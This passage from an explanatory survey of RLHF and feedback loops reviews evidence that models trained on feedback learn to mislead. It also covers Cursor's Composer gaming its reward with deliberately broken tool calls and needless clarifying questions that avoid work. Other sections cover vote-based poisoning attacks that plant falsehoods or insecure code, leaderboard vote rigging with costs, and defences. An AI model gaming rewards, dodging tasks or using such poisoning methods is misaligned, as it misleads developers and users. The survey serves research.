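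*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the original study's training code. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text, and the reward models weren't given the passages. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't identify a correct answer, but persuasive wording could still raise the score.

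They repeated the training with the general reward, a newer Llama model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model and shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but perhaps not all of the original result.

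The evaluators did approve more wrong answers, so this correction doesn't invalidate their judgements, but it does change the explanation for them. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic, since human judges can't check everything either. Raters do often lack the evidence they need, and a reward that can't detect errors will favour persuasive errors. The study is therefore evidence about training with a reward based on limited information, and much weaker evidence about RLHF in general. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites it for the more modest claim that training on feedback can induce manipulation or dishonesty.

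The programming result is harder to judge. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain that model or repeat the human evaluations for either task.

### Two errors in Cursor's reward accounting

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor trains its live coding agent, Composer, on user reactions. Cursor produces a new version every five hours and runs automatic tests on it before release. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The first two measures closely resemble the reactions used in training, so they are limited evidence that the code itself improved.

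Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. It has to issue a tool call in a valid format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and a discarded example counts as 0. A real attempt with a success probability of *p* has an expected reward of

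$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

A real attempt with a 30% chance of success scores −0.4 on average, so a broken call scores better. Discarded examples don't directly make broken calls more probable. But each failed attempt makes real attempts at similar tasks less probable, which makes the model's other options, including a broken call, more probable. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but this mechanism could produce them without any intent.

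Discarding these examples also makes the records misleading. Suppose Composer attempts 80 easy tasks with a 90% success rate and 20 hard ones with a 20% success rate, completing 76 of the 100. If it breaks the call on every hard task, it completes only 72, but its recorded success rate rises from 76% to 90% because the hard tasks are missing from the data. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then receive −1, which is never better than the result of a real attempt.

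The other error involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to respond to risky requests with a question. A reward of zero for staying silent is reasonable for Cursor Tab, which suggests edits unprompted as people type. But someone who gives Composer a task has asked for work, so an unnecessary question wastes their time.

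If asking a question scores 0 in the same example, it beats any edit with less than a 50% chance of success. A penalty of 0.4 for asking would lower that threshold to 30%, and a penalty of 1 would remove the incentive to ask even when a request was unclear. The actual flaw was more severe than in this example because the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it, but hasn't published the new formula.

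### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation. A simulation may record a higher score when a model cheats, whereas people trying to get work done will object. Each attempted cheat then serves as a bug report that helps Cursor improve its training. This requires users to notice the problem and react to it, and someone to monitor a metric that reveals it.

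Programmers can easily notice when an agent does nothing, but hidden faults are harder to see. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, experienced programmers who were paid for accuracy still approved 48% of the trained model's wrong programs. A fault that appears a week after an edit may also have no effect on that edit's reward, because Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour. Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a complete result. That would help catch faults visible in the result, but not those that emerge later.

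Even when users notice harmful advice, too few may react for their ratings to stand out. Suppose 2% of 10,000 conversations contain harmful advice, half of the 200 affected users recognise it, and 3% of those leave a thumbs-down. That adds three negative ratings to the 46 from ordinary use in the earlier invented example of 10,000 answers, an increase that would be easy to miss. The susceptible users that Williams and colleagues simulated gave even less warning, because they rewarded the harmful advice.

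The two Composer cases show why monitoring is needed in addition to user feedback. Users could see that a task had failed after a broken tool call, but the training system discarded the example, so their reactions couldn't correct the behaviour until Cursor changed that rule. Cursor caught the excess of questions by tracking how often Composer edited code, which the flawed reward had allowed to fall. Its account doesn't mention complaints from users.

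Jackson and colleagues also say that raising the reward must produce a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. That is true by definition, but gaming occurs when the reward doesn't capture what users want. Their argument is strongest for visible failures in work that users check soon afterwards, and weakest when the model earns approval by concealing a failure, because even an attentive user has nothing to report.

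## People who rate in bad faith

Most of Cursor's users want working code, but some people who rate outputs have other aims. If a product trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, anyone who can open an account can contribute to the training. False ratings look the same in the records as sincere ones.

Pranksters who vote down good answers for fun mostly add noise, because they have no common target. Votes from a campaign add up to a bias because they share a target, as when supporters of a political party agree to vote down every answer that criticises it. Commercial manipulators want to raise a product's standing or lower a rival's. Others want to plant a particular falsehood, and they only need to change what the model says on one subject.

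People outside AI companies can also have a financial reason to rate in bad faith, such as a bet on the result. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a security company's blog post, describes a bet on which company will have the best AI model, according to a public leaderboard, at noon US Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. In June 2026, a song briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart while people were betting on whether it would. Spotify later removed over 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song to fourth, but the bet had already paid out. Nobody has publicly shown that the streams and the bets were connected.

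### Planting false content with votes

Hillel and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tested how much an attacker could do with an ordinary account. The attacker could write prompts and vote on the answers, but couldn't write the answers or access the training system. The researchers mixed these votes with ordinary feedback and used KTO to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The main runs used 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker.

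| Planted content | Chosen in two-option questions | Appeared in free text |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51–65%, up from 5% | Only with far more false ratings |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Only with far more false ratings |
| An insecure coding habit | 53% | 60% |

Guessing would give 50% on a two-option question, so a rise from 5% to 51% may only mean the model had become unsure. Free text is a harder test. For invented facts, the model still gave its original answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were false. When half of 10,000 examples were false, 16% of its answers contained the planted content.

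The coding habit was to leave out the check that a program is connected to the genuine website. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier to plant because the model could already write the code with or without the check, so the attack only had to make leaving it out more likely. The attacks barely changed scores on a test of general knowledge, so a developer who relied on such a test would probably miss them.

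The attack was weaker with DPO, at only 11% for the multiple-choice test and 5% for free text, though Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable. They tested only small open models on a few subjects, and commercial developers may filter their feedback in ways outsiders can't see.

### Why the number of false ratings mattered more than their share

In the financial news test, 100 false ratings had a clear effect. Even with 100 ordinary examples for every false one, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time.

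Training works through the data in small batches and adjusts the model after each. Over one pass, the total push towards a false claim is roughly proportional to

$$N_{\text{false}}\,g + N_{\text{ordinary}}\,h$$

where *g* is the average push from a false rating and *h* the average push from an ordinary one. Ratings of recipes and spreadsheets have almost no effect on a claim about the stock market, so *h* is close to zero. Adding more of them adds more batches, but it doesn't cancel the false ratings, which all push the same way. An approval rate behaves differently. If 100 false thumbs-ups join 10,000 ordinary ratings, they can raise it by at most one percentage point.

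Ordinary ratings on the same subject protect the model, because *h* is then negative. Popular subjects should therefore be safer than obscure ones, such as an invented animal that nobody else is likely to ask about.

### Manipulated votes on public leaderboards

Researchers can study bad-faith rating on a larger scale with leaderboards, by adding false votes to real voting records. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, compare two models and see their names only after voting. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Researchers, including Wen and colleagues, have also trained reward models on Arena votes, so false votes can affect those models as well as the rankings.

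Hiding the models' names is meant to prevent favouritism, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple software could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. In a simulation based on 1.7 million real votes, 3,127 false votes moved the fifth-placed model to first. Casting them took 206,000 comparisons, because the chosen model rarely came up. *InterPol* (2026) found that better recognition reduces this effort.

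In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that also cast false votes in comparisons that didn't include the model being promoted. Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote against a close rival can help a model that isn't in the comparison. With 20,000 false votes, the promoted models rose about 10 places on average, compared with 4 when the attacker targeted only comparisons that included the promoted model.

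*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) reported similar tests on about 100,000 Arena votes for 55 models. Up to 10,000 false votes raised models by as many as 20 places, and a rise of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, because honest votes on the same models pull the scores back. The same small rise might therefore take 100,000 false votes on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes.

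Some methods of manipulating a ranking don't require false votes. Fleisig and colleagues raised one model from 33rd place to 18th by adding comparisons in Hungarian, in which it did well. Each of those votes could be sincere, but the ranking would no longer reflect what users in general prefer. A company could also submit copies of a model that loses to the company's own model but beats rival models. Together, these two methods raised models by up to 45 places.

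A few votes can change a close ranking. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the votes that most influenced Arena's top position. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the leader. On MT-Bench, which uses expert raters and carefully written prompts, it took 2.74% of the votes.

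These are all simulations, so they don't show how often anyone manipulates a live leaderboard. In January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts. But in October 2024, Zhao, Rush and Goyal had got an automated script past the site's bot checks (*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, 2024). They cast only tied votes, to avoid distorting the ranking. Arena has since worked on stronger defences, including logins.

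### False choices in repeated retraining

If a developer trains each new model on the outputs that users selected from the previous one, false choices can accumulate. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, worked out when this happens. Suppose honest users choose outputs in proportion to *e*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* is how much they like an output, and a share *φ* of users choose in proportion to *e*<sup>*s*</sup>, where *s* reflects the attacker's aims. When users choose from many outputs, their result implies that the average of *e*<sup>*r*</sup> changes in each round by

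$$(1-\varphi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} + \varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e^{r},e^{s})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{s}]}$$

The first term is never negative, so honest choices improve the model. The second is negative if attackers tend to choose what honest users dislike. If pranksters choose at random, the covariance is zero, so they slow the improvement without reversing it.

For example, suppose half of a model's outputs are good, honest users are three times as likely to choose any given good output as a bad one, and attackers always choose bad ones. Without attackers, the share of good outputs approaches 100% over many rounds. With 20% attackers it levels off at 70%, and with 40% attackers it falls to 40%. A minority of attackers can do this much damage because they choose more consistently than honest users.

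Wei and Zhang also tested an image generator with simulated users who liked aeroplanes most. When the users chose honestly, the generator produced more and more aeroplanes. When an attacker reversed the 20% of preference labels that would have the most effect, the generator drifted towards the images users liked least. Mixing in real photographs pulled the outputs towards the ordinary mix of subjects, but not towards what users preferred. The attacker in this test knew a lot about users' tastes, so a real one might do less damage.

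### Defences and what they cost

No defence can stop someone who hires enough real people, but a developer can make an attack expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates the cost of *N* actions as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{setup}}$$

where *m* is the number of actions allowed per account. Without defences, almost all of the cost is the setup, about $440 for the software that recognises the chosen model.

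**Caps on each account** reduce *m*. If each account could contribute only five ratings to training, the 200 false ratings in the main MIT experiment would need 40 accounts instead of one. Requiring a login or phone number makes each account cost more, though people may behave differently when they aren't anonymous. Caps also discard honest feedback. One option the leaderboard study suggests is a cap at the median user's activity, which would discard some ratings from nearly half of all users.

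**Reputation weights** give more influence to accounts with a reliable history. They work poorly when most people rate once or never, as in Cider Chat, and they give newcomers little say. An attacker can also build a reputation by voting honestly for a while. Castle warns that manipulators could keep pools of old, normal-looking accounts for this purpose. Cai and Li's estimates of attentiveness don't help against such attackers, because they treat bad ratings as random.

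**Anomaly detection** looks for accounts whose votes differ from everyone else's. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the site, gives each vote a score *p*, which is small if few earlier voters made the same choice on that pair of models. It then adds up the scores for *j* votes:

$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j}\ln p_i$$

The test flags a user if *M*<sub>j</sub> is higher than chance would plausibly produce. At the stricter of two settings, 15 votes in a row with *p* = 0.2 are just enough to flag a user. This setting caught 13 of 25 abnormal users and wrongly flagged 1 of 25 normal ones. *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for scientific questions, adopted the same test.

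The abnormal users in that trial were easy to detect, such as people who typed "hi" a hundred times. In simulations by Min and colleagues, an attacker who voted normally about a fifth of the time reduced a similar detector's success rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. The operator can publish a slightly altered ranking so that anyone who votes to match it in order to look normal stands out, but this makes the ranking less accurate for everyone.

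**Discarding votes on contrived prompts** is aimed at attackers who can't write the model's answers and must prompt it to produce the ones they want. Arena already removes the most repeated prompts. The leaderboard study estimates that rejecting reused prompts would cost an attacker about $2.20 per action, or roughly $450,000 for the 206,000 comparisons above. But honest users also write strange prompts, for fiction, games or testing, and a filter would lose some of their feedback. It also wouldn't catch the Hungarian prompts, which were ordinary. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by type and giving each group equal weight. *Exploring Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) proposes an official ranking based only on supplied prompts and verified users, with a separate one for people's own questions. The official ranking would be harder to manipulate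 but would no longer reflect the tasks people bring.

### What a signed rating proves

A cryptographic signature is a code that the user's device computes from the rating and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed the rating and that nobody has altered it since. It identifies a person only if someone has verified who owns the key. The signed record must also include the prompt, the answer and a unique number. Otherwise someone could attach a genuine thumbs-up to a different answer or submit it twice.

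Signing each rating with the rater's key would help a developer detect forged records and remove everything a dishonest account had sent. It wouldn't show that a rating is sincere, because someone paid to praise a false claim can still produce a valid signature. It also wouldn't show whether one person holds several keys. And linking each rating to a key may discourage people from rating sensitive conversations.

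### Filtering and minority opinion

Wei and Zhang warn that removing outliers can also remove the genuine preferences of minority groups. In the Arena test, for example, someone who sincerely and consistently holds minority views, such as preferring one model to another when only 20% of people do, gets the same score as an attacker who pretends to hold them.

The test can wrongly flag many honest raters. Suppose 100 of 10,000 raters are attackers, and the test performs as it did in the small trial. It would catch 52 attackers and wrongly flag 396 honest raters, so about 88% of the people it removed would be honest. If many of those honest raters shared a language or religion, the model would learn less about what that group wants.

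Disagreement is also common among careful raters. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and unlimited time. The students' agreement never exceeded 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement.

This is a good reason not to discard ratings just because they are unusual, but developers can still use other defences. Caps apply equally to popular and unpopular opinions. Developers can also look for signs of coordination, such as accounts created together or run from the same devices, which depend less on what people believe. These signs can mislead, since students at one school may share a network and a patients' group may sincerely ask its members to vote down dangerous advice. A developer could reduce the weight of suspicious ratings until someone reviews them, and check whether the filter removes more ratings from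 some languages or regions than from others.

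## How a model's errors return as its training data

A model can get worse over repeated rounds of training even if nobody rates in bad faith. In a feedback loop, a model's outputs shape the data developers use to train its next version, which can then learn the earlier version's mistakes. Such a loop can form when the model labels new data itself, when people select among its outputs, or when its outputs change what people believe or like, and so how they rate later outputs.

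### Labels from the model itself

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) use photo tagging as an example. Some people tag their photos by hand, while others accept the tags that a model suggests. If the model often tags female doctors as nurses, those tags end up on the web, and a developer who collects photos there will train the next model on them. The procedure they study has three steps:

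1. Train a model on examples that people have labelled.
2. Collect *m* new examples with labels from people and *k* with labels from the current model.
3. Add both to the existing data, train a new model from scratch, and return to step 2.

Taori and Hashimoto track one measure of bias, such as the share of photos tagged "nurse". Suppose each model's labels are at most *δ* more biased than its training data. They prove that no later model's bias can exceed that of the human labels by more than

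$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

To see why, let *B* be the model's excess bias after many rounds. By then, the model has labeled about *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the data, so the data's excess bias is *kB*/(*m* + *k*). The model adds at most *δ* to that, so *B* ≤ *kB*/(*m* + *k*) + *δ*, which rearranges to the bound. If *δ* is 2 percentage points, the limit is 4 points when people label half the new examples and 10 points when they label a fifth.

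A model with a small *δ* is calibrated in the sense that its labels have nearly the same mix as its training data. Suppose a set of photos shows women in hospital clothing, two-thirds of them nurses, and nothing in the pictures reveals their jobs. A model that always gives the most probable label tags everyone as a nurse. This achieves the best possible accuracy, 67%, but raises the share labeled as nurses from 67% to 100%. A model that picks labels at random in proportion to their probabilities keeps the share at 67% and so adds no bias to the next model's training data, but it is only 56% accurate.

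The experiments mostly fit this explanation. In an image-recognition task where half the pictures showed dogs, the initial bias was tiny. After 90 rounds with 80% of new labels from the model, the share of dog labels had risen by only 0.8%, and overall accuracy had improved because there was more data. The bias was much larger for photos of activities such as cooking, where about 70% of the labelled people were women but the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, that share had risen to 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. In activities where men were the majority, the share labelled as men grew instead.

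Taori and Hashimoto also had a small language model complete sentences and then trained it on the results. They used the number of quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model picked each word at random from the likely ones, the average number of quotation marks per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the predicted limit. They had estimated *δ* from the first model, so the prediction was only approximate. Toxic language didn't increase with either method.

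The bound holds only if the human labels cover the same kinds of examples as the model's labels. If people label only cases where the model is uncertain, they never correct its confident errors, and the bound no longer applies.

### Outputs that people select

Midjourney, an image generator, shows four pictures for each prompt, and users can choose one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. A model trained on that dataset learns from earlier outputs that people liked.

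Suppose half of a chatbot's answers to some kind of question are pleasing but wrong, and the rest are right. Users see two answers at a time and choose the pleasing one 60% of the time when the pair contains one of each. The developer then trains the next version only on the chosen answers. If *p* is the share of pleasing wrong answers, a fraction *p*² of pairs contains two of them, and 2*p*(1 − *p*) contains one of each. The next version's share is therefore

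$$p' = p^2 + 1.2\,p(1-p)$$

The share rises from 50% to 55%, then 60%, then 65%. After ten rounds it is 89%, and it eventually approaches 100%. The users' preference stays at 60% throughout, but each round starts from answers that earlier choices have already filtered.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this process in general. Users see *K* outputs and choose one in proportion to *e*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* is how much they like it. With two outputs this is the Bradley–Terry model, and the example above corresponds to a difference in *r* of about 0.41. If the next model reproduces the selected outputs exactly and *K* is very large, the new probability of output *x* is

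$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Each round multiplies an output's probability by *e*<sup>*r*</sup>, apart from a common factor. After *t* rounds the multiplier is *e*<sup>*tr*</sup>, the same as in a single run of RLHF with a penalty of *β* = 1/*t*. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to *β* = 0.1, the setting that raised the share of agreeable answers from 20% to 65% in the earlier example. Choosing outputs and retraining on them has this effect even if nobody builds a reward model or intends to optimise anything.

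Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of *e*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* measures how much users like an output, keeps rising until only the best-liked outputs remain. When users like what is good for them, quality improves but variety shrinks. The same theorem implies that right answers disappear if users prefer pleasing wrong ones.

The selection rule can also favour some outputs by accident. In one experiment, a model generated 50,000 small pictures in each round, and a simulated user selected 2,500 of them for training. The user preferred pictures that an image classifier recognised with high confidence, regardless of subject. The ten subjects were about equally common at first, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, so their shares became more and more unequal.

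### How reference data holds the loop in place

Reference data comes from outside the loop, such as answers that people wrote or photographs from before the model existed. In the chatbot example, suppose half of each round's training data is reference data in which the share of pleasing wrong answers is always 50%. Then

$$p' = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5\,\big[p^2 + 1.2\,p(1-p)\big]$$

The share rises to 52.5%, then about 54%, and settles near 55%. The users' choices still pull it up in every round, but the pull from the reference data grows as the share moves away from 50%, until the two balance. Smaller amounts of reference data allow a larger shift:

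| Reference data in each round | Long-run share of pleasing wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 89% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 51% |

Mixing in reference data keeps the model close to that data, including its errors. If 10% of the reference answers were pleasing but wrong, a half-and-half mix would settle at about 12%, even if the model had started at 50%. Improving the reference data would therefore help far more than adding more data of the same quality.

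Ferbach and colleagues give a general limit on how far such a mixture can move. With *λ* selected outputs for every reference example, the divergence between the model and the reference data stays below

$$-\log\big(1 - \lambda(K-1)\big)$$

as long as *λ* is less than 1/(*K* − 1). For pairs, more than half of the data must be reference data. For four pictures at a time, more than three-quarters must be. The half-and-half example is just outside this condition and is stable anyway, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The limit is also loose. With pairs and twice as much reference data as selected data it is 0.69, while the actual divergence in the chatbot example would be about 0.001. When the researchers mixed real photographs into the picture experiment in that two-to-one ratio, the ten subjects stayed about equally common, and the user's average satisfaction still rose before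 levelling off.

The effect also depends on whether developers replace old data or add to it. Ferbach and colleagues assume that each round's selected outputs replace those of the round before, whereas Taori and Hashimoto keep all earlier data. If the developer in the chatbot example did the same and added an equal batch of winners each time, the share after ten rounds would be 60% instead of 89%. It would keep rising, but more and more slowly, because each new batch would be a smaller part of the total.

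### Users who want different things

The theory so far assumes that everyone likes the same outputs. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) instead models two groups of users who take turns at random, with the first group making a fraction *q* of the choices. If the groups like clearly different outputs and neither group is too small, the model settles on a mixture of both without any reference data. As the groups' preferences become more distinct, the share of outputs the first group prefers approaches *q*.

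The proof assumes that users choose from a very large number of outputs, and this assumption does much of the work. Suppose there are two kinds of answer, and members of each group prefer their own kind 80% of the time in a direct comparison. The choice formula shows how large a group must be for its favourite kind to recover after becoming rare:

| Answers shown at once | Group must make more than this share of choices |
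|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| Very many | 20% |

A user who sees many answers can nearly always find one of the kind they prefer, even if it is rare, and choosing it keeps that kind in the training data. If they see only two, most pairs contain only the common kind, so they can't choose the rare one. The result then depends only on the average preference, and the smaller group's favourites disappear. In this simple case, a diverse user base wouldn't prevent that loss in chatbots that show two answers side by side.

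Falahati and colleagues tested unequal groups on an image generator with ten subjects. When two simulated groups made equal numbers of choices, the model's images were about as varied as if they showed three subjects equally often. When the split was 30 to 70, the variety fell to the equivalent of about one subject, hardly different from the result with a single group. With five equal groups, the model kept the equivalent of about five subjects, and its images were also more realistic.

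Falahati and colleagues interpret the stable mixture as a fair bargain between the groups because, in an idealised case, it maximises a weighted product of their gains. The bargain is based on what people like, so if one group likes flattering wrong answers, a stable mixture keeps producing them, and other users receive some too.

### Models that train on each other's outputs

Web data contains the outputs of many models, so the users of one product can influence another. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that each learn from real data, their own outputs and the other's. It proves that both models converge if each trains on a large enough share of real data, but the result may not be what either group of users wants.

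In one experiment, simulated users of the first image generator liked warm colours and users of the second liked cool ones. At first, each model's training data was half real and half selected outputs. Zhang and colleagues then gave the first model 2,000 more selected pictures per round, on top of its usual 8,000 training examples. When no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, the extra pictures brought it closer to its own users' taste. When the share was larger, they moved it further away, because many of the selected pictures came from a model whose users wanted the opposite.

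This adds a condition to the single-model theory. Whether more human choices help depends on who made them and why, and developers who collect data from the web often can't find that out.

### Small models trained every night

The theories mostly assume that each model reproduces its training data exactly, and the accompanying experiments run for a few dozen rounds. Kongsilp tested a less idealized loop for longer, in 127 simulated deployments of small language models. In every run except a few untrained controls, the model attempted 30 tasks a day, a judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained on those attempts overnight.

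Most runs took place in a simulated online shop. The score, from 0 to 100, measured how well the model's purchases matched the requests on a fixed test, and it was about 13 before training. The table gives averages, mostly over five runs:

| Who decided what to learn from | Day 14 | End of longest runs |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 | 61 (day 365, one run) |
| The model itself | 27 | |
| The model itself, after seeing the user's reaction | 23 | 5 (day 365) |
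| A separate model that read the user's reaction | 23 | |
| A stricter version of that reader | 45 | 15 (day 60) |

The self-judging models had learned quickly at first. After a week, those that didn't see the user's reaction averaged 55, and those that did averaged 45. Both kinds then lost most of the gain, and the models that saw the reaction didn't recover it in the year-long runs. Kongsilp tried four designs for the trainable part of the model, and the score fell with all of them, including those that protected earlier learning.

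The first reader's five runs averaged 23, but two reached 55 and 57, while the other three collapsed to between 0 and 3 after a single night. In each of those three, the reader had scored one to three conversations as successes when the user had politely given up. One simulated shopper, for whom the model had bought nothing, wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this the top score, and the model trained on the failed attempt. From then on it produced mostly failures, some of which also drew polite thanks, and failed attempts made up 96–100% of the three models' training data.

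The stricter reader first checks whether a message gives a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version, but it also recognised fewer real acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of its five runs stayed close to the true-outcome runs for two weeks, and the fifth collapsed after learning from one give-up on the first night.

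The four surviving runs' scores then fell from 53–60 on day 14 to 9–22 on day 60, although only 2–10% of their lessons were failures. They were learning from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the true-outcome runs. Having so few lessons is an obvious possible cause, but Kongsilp hasn't established that it was responsible. Some runs in an earlier experiment kept their gains with even fewer lessons, but they lasted only 14 days, and the four declining runs had also done well for that long. Limiting a true-outcome run to two lessons a day would test this explanation directly.

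Runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons generally ended with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81 across the 97 two-week shopping runs that learned from at least one attempt. This is partly circular, as Kongsilp points out, because a model that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from. Leaving out the true-outcome runs, which had no failed lessons, weakens the correlation to −0.61.

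The first night is better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a separate reader, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those runs ended between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and its model never learned from anything.

The skill learned in the shop may be unusually fragile, however. Before training, the models completed a purchase on only 19% of test tasks. The successful ones learned to do so 99% of the time, but the products they bought matched the requests no better than before. They had mostly learned to press the buy button, which a few examples could teach or undo. A more complex skill might survive a round of bad training data.

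Kongsilp also used the stricter reader in the customer-service test described earlier, in which customers couldn't see the outcome and 80% of the lessons came from failures they had thanked the model for. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days, and to 13% when it learned only from true successes. About three-quarters of those successes came from airline tasks, where its success rate rose from 28% to 35%. On phone support, which it never practised, the rate fell from 32% to 10%. The size of these changes is uncertain because there were only three runs of each kind and no untrained runs for comparison. But they suggest that a loop can narrow a model's abilities even when every lesson is correct, because the model collects more lessons on the tasks it already does well.

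### Outputs that change people's judgement

In all the loops above, people's standards stay fixed while the model changes. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether an AI's errors can also change how people judge. Fifty people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

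Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The cause was noise in the answers, only 63% of which were correct. When the researchers trained the network on accurate labels with a 3-point lean towards "sad", it leaned by 3 points too. When they trained it on random labels with the same lean, it answered "more sad" every time. As in the nurse example, if the picture offers little information about the label, the most accurate strategy is to always guess the more common label. Random errors, which average out when a developer counts votes, can therefore magnify a bias when a model learns from them.

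In the last stage, a new group of people judged the faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed. The more important measure was their first answer to each new group of faces, before they saw what the network said about it:

| Stage | First answers that were "more sad" |
|---|---|
| Before using the AI | 49.9% |
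| Average while using the AI | 56.3% |
| First block with the AI | 50.7% |
| Last block with the AI | 61.4% |

People had picked up the network's bias and applied it to faces before seeing the network's judgments of them. In the last block, their bias was more than three times the bias in the network's training data. The bias didn't grow when people saw other people's answers instead of the network's, and it grew less when they believed that the AI was a person. People who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate, so an AI's tendencies spread to people whether they are good or bad.

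The judgement was difficult, the faces appeared only briefly, and participants heard that the AI had been trained for the task, so deferring to it was reasonable. People may be less easily influenced on subjects they know well. The experiment also followed the loop only from people to the AI and back to people. It did not train another network on the shifted answers. If a developer did that, fresh human ratings would no longer be independent of the model's errors. Dohnány et al. propose that long conversations with chatbots can create a similar loop in vulnerable users, in which the chatbot's tendencies and the person's biases reinforce maladaptive beliefs.

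### When preferences follow the model

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this kind of change to the theory of selected data. After each round, users' preferences *w* move a fraction *β* of the way towards the average features of the model's outputs, written *φ̄*:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

Without reference data, any output can become the only one left if its features are distinct and it starts with a large enough lead. The lead makes users like it more and choose it more often, so the next model produces more of it. With enough reference data, the outcome is the same whatever the starting point.

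A variation on the chatbot example shows both results. Suppose users are indifferent when half of the answers they see are pleasing but wrong, and become 4 percentage points more likely to choose such an answer for every 10-point rise in its share. A share that starts at 55% reaches 77% after ten rounds and approaches 100%, while one that starts at 45% falls to 23% and approaches zero. Two chatbots that start out almost the same end up giving opposite kinds of answers, and the users of each come to prefer the kind it gives.

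If 10% of the training data is reference data with a share of 50%, the final share still depends on the starting share, but it settles at 83% or 17%. Once reference data exceeds a sixth of the total, both chatbots return to 50%. A small increase in reference data can therefore remove the dependence on the starting share, which doesn't happen when preferences are fixed.

The condition in Wei and colleagues' proof is much stricter than this. In their main experiments, users' choices depended strongly on their preferences, and for that setting the proof allows only about one selected output per ten billion training examples. The experiments used one in ten, and the image generator still produced all ten subjects in nearly equal numbers, whether users had started out preferring aeroplanes or cats. When the generator trained only on selected pictures, the users' initial favourite grew from about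 10% to over 95% of the output in 20 rounds.

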